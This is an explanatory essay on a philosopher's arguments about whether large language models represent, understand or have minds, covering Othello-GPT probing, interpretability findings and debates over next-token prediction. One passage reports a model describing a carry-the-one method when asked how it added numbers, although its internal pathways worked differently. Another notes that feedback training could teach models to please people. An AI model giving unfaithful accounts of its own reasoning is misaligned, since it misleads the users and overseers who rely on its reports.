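Grzankowski found a better candidate in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board and capture each other's discs by trapping them between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, such as "E3", until it could predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model might have learned only which moves tend to follow which, as the octopus did with words.

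Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that read information off a model's activations. The probes could identify which squares were empty and which discs were on the others. This alone does not show that the model used the information, because activations can contain patterns that mean something to a researcher but have no effect on the output. Such a pattern would be like a meaning that only an engineer reads into a machine.

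They therefore changed the activations partway through a computation to represent a disc on one square in a different state, then let the model carry on. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the model contains something like a board and uses it to choose moves.

If this finding holds, and if the states affect the moves because of what they represent, Grzankowski thinks Othello-GPT shows "a real spark of intelligence", though he does not call it an intelligent Othello player. Editing a state does not settle the second condition, because it shows only what the state does now. Dretske's theory also requires an explanation of how the state came to do that. Training is a plausible explanation, since a model that keeps track of the board will predict legal moves better, but Li and colleagues' edits did not test it directly.

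Other philosophers, including Lisa Titus, drew more sceptical conclusions from similar premises. Like Grzankowski, Titus argues that one has to examine an LLM's internal workings to tell whether it is intelligent, but according to Blackman, in *Ethical Machines*, she thinks those workings count against its being intelligent. Grzankowski says that he and Titus largely agree, except that she seems more doubtful that suitable representations are emerging.

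### What are the model's states about?

Grzankowski raises a serious difficulty in a footnote and leaves it for future work. On Dretske's theory, a state represents a feature of the world by first indicating it. Othello-GPT has never had contact with a board, so it is unclear how one of its states could indicate that a square is empty.

He mentions three possible answers. The model's meanings might come from the people who produced its training data, although it isn't obvious that the model uses those meanings. They might come from people who reward or correct its answers, although the model doesn't intend to refer to what those people refer to. Or meaning might depend only on how a system's internal states relate to one another, in which case no contact with a board is necessary. He also suggests that the states may be about the Othello board in the abstract rather than any physical board.

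The last suggestion is attractive for Othello because a complete list of moves determines the position, so a state that depends on the moves can indicate the position perfectly. It helps less with ordinary language, since no list of sentences determines where the coconuts are. So even if Othello-GPT passes Grzankowski's test, it doesn't follow that an LLM could pass it for the word "coconut".

A related problem is saying exactly what a state represents. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog that snaps at a fly represents it as a fly, as a small dark thing or as food. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations are easier to interpret if one assumes it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Grzankowski took this to suggest that careful experiments can rule out some answers about what a state represents.

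The answer can matter outside philosophy. Grzankowski imagines two AI systems that each reject every Hispanic American who applies for a mortgage. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that exactly those applicants happen to have. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. He thinks a bank should shut down both, but that only the second is "implementing bigotry and racism". Nobody could tell the systems apart by their outputs or by correlation, since the property and the ethnicity always go together. That would require knowing what their internal states represent, so he wants interpretability researchers to look for representations as well as low-level mechanisms.

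### Evidence from larger models

By February 2025 Grzankowski was calling his approach "deep benchmarking", which means evaluating a system by the mechanisms it uses as well as by its score. In the abstract for his talk *Benchmarking Intelligence Better* (University of Oxford, 2025), he said that current LLMs plausibly contain mechanisms that support some intelligent activities, but that these activities are "a good way off from anything like semantic understanding" and even further from artificial general intelligence.

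A month later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the same kind of test to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between reading "Dallas" and answering "Austin", the model activated internal features associated with Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features associated with California, it answered "Sacramento". As with Othello-GPT, the edit is good evidence that the model uses the features, but it doesn't settle whether the Texas features are about Texas itself or only about how people write about Texas.

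The same researchers also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school. Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt either.

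## What has he argued about language models since then?

Grzankowski's first paper on AI raised the worry that a language model might only predict which words come next. By August 2024, he and two other philosophers, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, were arguing against that view in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They accept that an LLM writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, but deny that this is all it does. Half of their argument draws on biology. *Inquiry*, which also published his first AI paper, had published this one by January 2025.

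Their main example of the view they reject comes from Murray Shanahan, Grzankowski's co-author on the AI glossary, who wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He did not mean this as a put-down, since he also thought predicting tokens was enough to solve reasoning problems a model had never seen.

The three authors distinguish this view from the charge, made by Emily Bender and colleagues in 2021, that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that produce strings of words without knowing what they mean. A system that predicts words might also understand them, at least in principle, and real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything. The authors leave open whether LLMs are sensitive to meaning, but suspect that the answer depends largely on whether a word's meaning could consist in how it is used alongside other words.

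### Play-Doh and WD-40

Hardly anyone says that LLMs only multiply numbers, though that would be even more reductive than saying they only predict words. Developers adjust the numbers until the model predicts words well, so predicting words is what the model is for. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the same standard to consider whether LLMs have functions beyond word prediction. On the theory they use, a thing's function is what its makers designed or refined it to do, and that can change.

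Play-Doh went on sale as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40's makers, by contrast, developed it to displace water from machine parts and seem to have left the basic formula alone, even though many people now use it as a lubricant. The paper concludes that WD-40 is still just a water displacer that happens to lubricate well.

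Chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because developers refine them further for a new use. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it again for a more specific task, such as writing medical reports. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people would like. This further training makes the model a question answerer as well as a word predictor.

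The argument does not cover models without further training. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Buckner calls these "pure" LLMs and gives GPT-3 and BERT as examples. A user can get answers from GPT-3 by writing a prompt that an answer would naturally follow, but by the WD-40 standard this only shows that people have found another use for a word predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber say that LLMs typically get more training, which is true of commercial chatbots, but their title also covers models that don't.

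### Genes and tokens

Their biological argument is about explanation, and it would apply to GPT-3 too. Suppose one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The baseball model can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so that fact can't explain the difference. A defender of the slogan could reply that the models learned from different texts, but would still have to say what they learned. According to the paper, each learned a network of associations among tokens, which reflects the structure of whole sentences and paragraphs.

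The authors compare the slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised ten years later. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Selfish genetic elements are a problem for it. These are stretches of DNA that make as many copies of themselves as possible, often disrupting the genome they belong to. To understand them, biologists have to consider both selection on the element, which favours copying, and selection on the genome, which favours keeping the whole genome working. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with the world affect which replicators spread.

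In the analogy, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that reductionism is tempting in both fields because people think that explaining how something is built explains everything about it. But an LLM could add one token at a time and still write nonsense. It writes sensible answers because its attention heads let it use many earlier tokens, and the relations between them, to produce the next one.

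They also see a formal connection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner tries a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, much as a successful type becomes more common in a population. This describes training on human feedback better than the original training on text. In text training, the language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure raises the probability of the one that came next, rather than rewarding the model for a word it tried.

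Few people who call LLMs next-token predictors would deny that attention heads matter. Shanahan could say that the network of associations is how an LLM predicts so well, rather than something it does besides predicting. So the argument works best against people who use the slogan to dismiss the question of what LLMs have learned.

### Two arguments against minds in LLMs

In 2025 Grzankowski turned from what LLMs do to whether they have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (June 2025) uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some descriptions of LLMs in mental terms are warranted, and "deflationism" for the view that none are. He wrote it as an equal co-author with Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who work at Google, and Henry Shevlin, who works at the University of Cambridge.

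They start with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you wouldn't need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind. It would be arbitrary to change your view just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. LLMs converse coherently and know about many subjects, so the four authors think people should take them to have minds unless there is a special reason to think that appearances mislead. Deflationists have offered two such reasons.

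One argument is that LLMs' successes are brittle. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that can work out what people believe should cope with small changes to a false-belief test, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman found that such changes could make LLMs fail.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that failures can count against an ability, but only if lacking that ability best explains them. In 2024, LLMs often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they do not receive the word letter by letter. A model may receive it as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like a problem with eyesight than with thinking.

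People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though Noah built the Ark. LLMs made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 and 2025, users found that LLMs gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. In both cases a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer, and nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

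To rule out memorised answers, testers need problems unlike those in the model's training data, but companies rarely publish that data, and nobody has settled how different the problems have to be. Testers must also decide which features of human thinking are essential. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. A system without this discomfort has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of what belief is, but it could still have beliefs if the discomfort only tends to accompany belief in humans.

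All these failures come from models from 2023 to 2025. Models that reason step by step before they answer can now count the letters in "strawberry", and the older mistakes don't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 get wrong. This progress probably weakens the argument from brittleness more than the philosophical replies do, because the argument depends on examples of failure. The progress won't persuade a deflationist who thinks that newer models have just learned more answers.

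The other reason to distrust appearances is the way companies build and train LLMs. Some deflationists argue that if matrix multiplication and next-token prediction fully explain what an LLM writes, there seems to be no need to suppose that it believes anything. The four authors respond that the two explanations may not compete. A neuroscientist might explain why a man reached for a glass purely in terms of his neurons, and it could still be true that he reached for it because he wanted a drink. Deflationists therefore have to explain why the same couldn't be true of LLMs.

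Training on next-token prediction doesn't rule out reasoning either. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to supply the conclusion of an argument, so predicting the next token can be a reasoning task. A model might get it right from memory, but the training objective doesn't require this. This point could also help Grzankowski with pure models such as GPT-3, since next-token prediction, their only training, included many tasks of this kind.

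Even where the explanations do compete, the simpler one is not always better. "It predicts the next token" would fit anything an LLM wrote, so it is little help in predicting what the model will be able to do. By contrast, if a model can work out what people believe, it should pass other tests of that ability, and researchers can check whether it does. Grzankowski and his co-authors make an exception for consciousness. LLMs learn from many human descriptions of experience, which may be enough to explain why they produce such descriptions themselves.

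Other deflationists think an LLM's history rules out some mental capacities. Bender and colleagues argued that an LLM's text can't be based on a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that LLMs may learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict what they write. They find this especially plausible for training on human feedback, where the rewards come from a separate model that estimates people's preferences. But such rewards could teach an LLM to please people without teaching it to represent what they want. So the reply shows that Bender and colleagues haven't established their claim, but it doesn't show that LLMs model their readers.

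### Modest inflationism

*Deflating Deflationism* ends with a positive proposal, "modest inflationism". People readily say that a chatbot knows or wants something, and the four authors count this as evidence about how to understand knowing and wanting. The evidence is weak because common usage can be mistaken, as it was when people said that ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, understood them. But usage is still a sensible place to begin. Botanists found that kelp isn't a plant, yet they needed the everyday word "plant" to know roughly which natural group they were looking for.

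How far to trust usage depends on the mental state. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, believing that it is raining means having an internal state that represents that it is raining and has the effects that such a belief normally has. This account is undemanding because it doesn't mention feelings or a body, and an LLM might satisfy it. The authors think desire and knowledge have undemanding accounts too. They are much more cautious about moral agency, imaginative creativity and consciousness, which many theorists think requires emotional sensitivity and self-awareness.

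The paper does not commit to Fodor's account of belief, which may be false. It claims only that the account is plausible, and that an LLM that met its conditions would have beliefs in Fodor's sense. This can look trivial, since anyone can define "belief" so that chatbots have beliefs. The paper replies that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary. Human belief may involve more, but the paper argues that the conditions still pick out a simpler state, which it calls "F-belief", that is real and "genuinely mental".

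The reply works only if F-beliefs are mental. A deflationist could agree that LLMs contain states that fit Fodor's description but still insist that nothing is mental without, say, consciousness. The paper has no argument that would persuade this opponent. It also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that LLMs have such states, and doesn't try to show that any particular model has them.

### Has he changed his mind?

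In early 2024 Grzankowski held that an LLM's behaviour could not show that it was intelligent. By mid-2025 he and his co-authors were treating behaviour as a reason to ascribe a mind. These claims are consistent, because a reason can be good without being conclusive. They also have different subjects, since the 2024 paper was about intelligence and understanding, while modest inflationism is mainly about belief, desire and knowledge. Fodor's conditions concern a system's internal states, so confirming that an LLM has F-beliefs would require looking inside it, as Grzankowski had recommended in 2024.

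In the period between the two papers, his position was much closer to that of the earlier one. In the abstract for his University of Oxford talk of 5 February 2025, he complained that current tests often fail to distinguish intelligence from sophisticated mimicry. He mentioned the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. He offered deep benchmarking as a way to deal with such cases.

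The papers are harder to reconcile on whether to ascribe a mind to a system before anyone has examined its inner workings. In 2024 Grzankowski stressed that we trust a child's test results because of what we already know about children, and that we have no such knowledge about GPT-4, which suggests suspending judgment. *Deflating Deflationism* recommends ascribing a mind until someone finds a good reason not to, and doubts that facts about training usually provide one. The earlier advice seems safer. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing would probably converse well whether or not it had a mind, so good conversation is weaker evidence of a mind in its case than in a pen-pal's. As one of four equal authors, Grzankowski may also have been less committed to the later advice than the paper suggests.

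### Students, human abilities and AI risk

Grzankowski has also written about what people should use AI for. *Are students outsourcing the wrong tasks to AI?*, his July 2025 article for Times Higher Education, starts from the rule that people should let AI do a task if only the result matters and AI does it well. He is happy, for example, to leave his own spelling to a spellchecker.

He thinks the rule often fails in education. Someone who just wants a working website can let AI fix the code, but a computer science student who does so misses practice in patience and careful reasoning. Music students likewise train their ears by correcting recordings that software could correct. Students may object that AI will always be available at work, but Grzankowski answers that curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to see things from another perspective are worth having for their own sake. He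 therefore wants teachers to decide case by case, asking whether a task helps form the student's mind.

He extends this to philosophy students, who might learn logical precision from writing code they will never need. The article cites no evidence on whether they would. If this precision doesn't carry over from code to philosophy, they would do better to spend the time on philosophy.

Grzankowski applies a similar idea to AI research as a whole in "Human amplification, intelligent agents, and the aims of AI research", a newer paper written with T. Jha and the AI safety researcher Tom Everitt for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the field should aim mainly at systems that augment people's abilities and preserve their agency. The three think that measuring success by how well a machine replicates human agency encourages people to delegate tasks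 instead, which brings its own problems of control and power.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite that paper on human agency, and their own experiments at Google DeepMind show how hard amplification can be. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then showed people search results and quotations that the AI had found, and used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%, higher than people or the AI had achieved alone. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. After the raters had more practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping.

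Grzankowski has said little about AI risk, and his one remark about existential threat concerns his best-known theme, next-token prediction. He and his colleagues wrote in 2024 that if LLMs and future AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame them for biased outputs. They wanted to show that it matters whether people describe AI this way. They did not say that AI is such a threat, or how likely a catastrophe might be. On 13 February 2025, Grzankowski spoke at an Oxford colloquium called "Two Mistakes in AI Design?", which Oxford Talks lists with the philosophers Ruth Chang, Philipp Koralus and John Tasioulas.

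The remark is doubtful even as a conditional. Direct replies to Grzankowski's papers on AI are hard to find, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also treats "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, because developers can connect an LLM to tools. Its predicted tokens can then become actions, and the results of those actions feed into its next predictions. One such system, GeneGPT, could search genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while LLMs without tools scored at most 0.44. A system like this can act on the world, and so might do harm, even if it only predicts the next token at each step.
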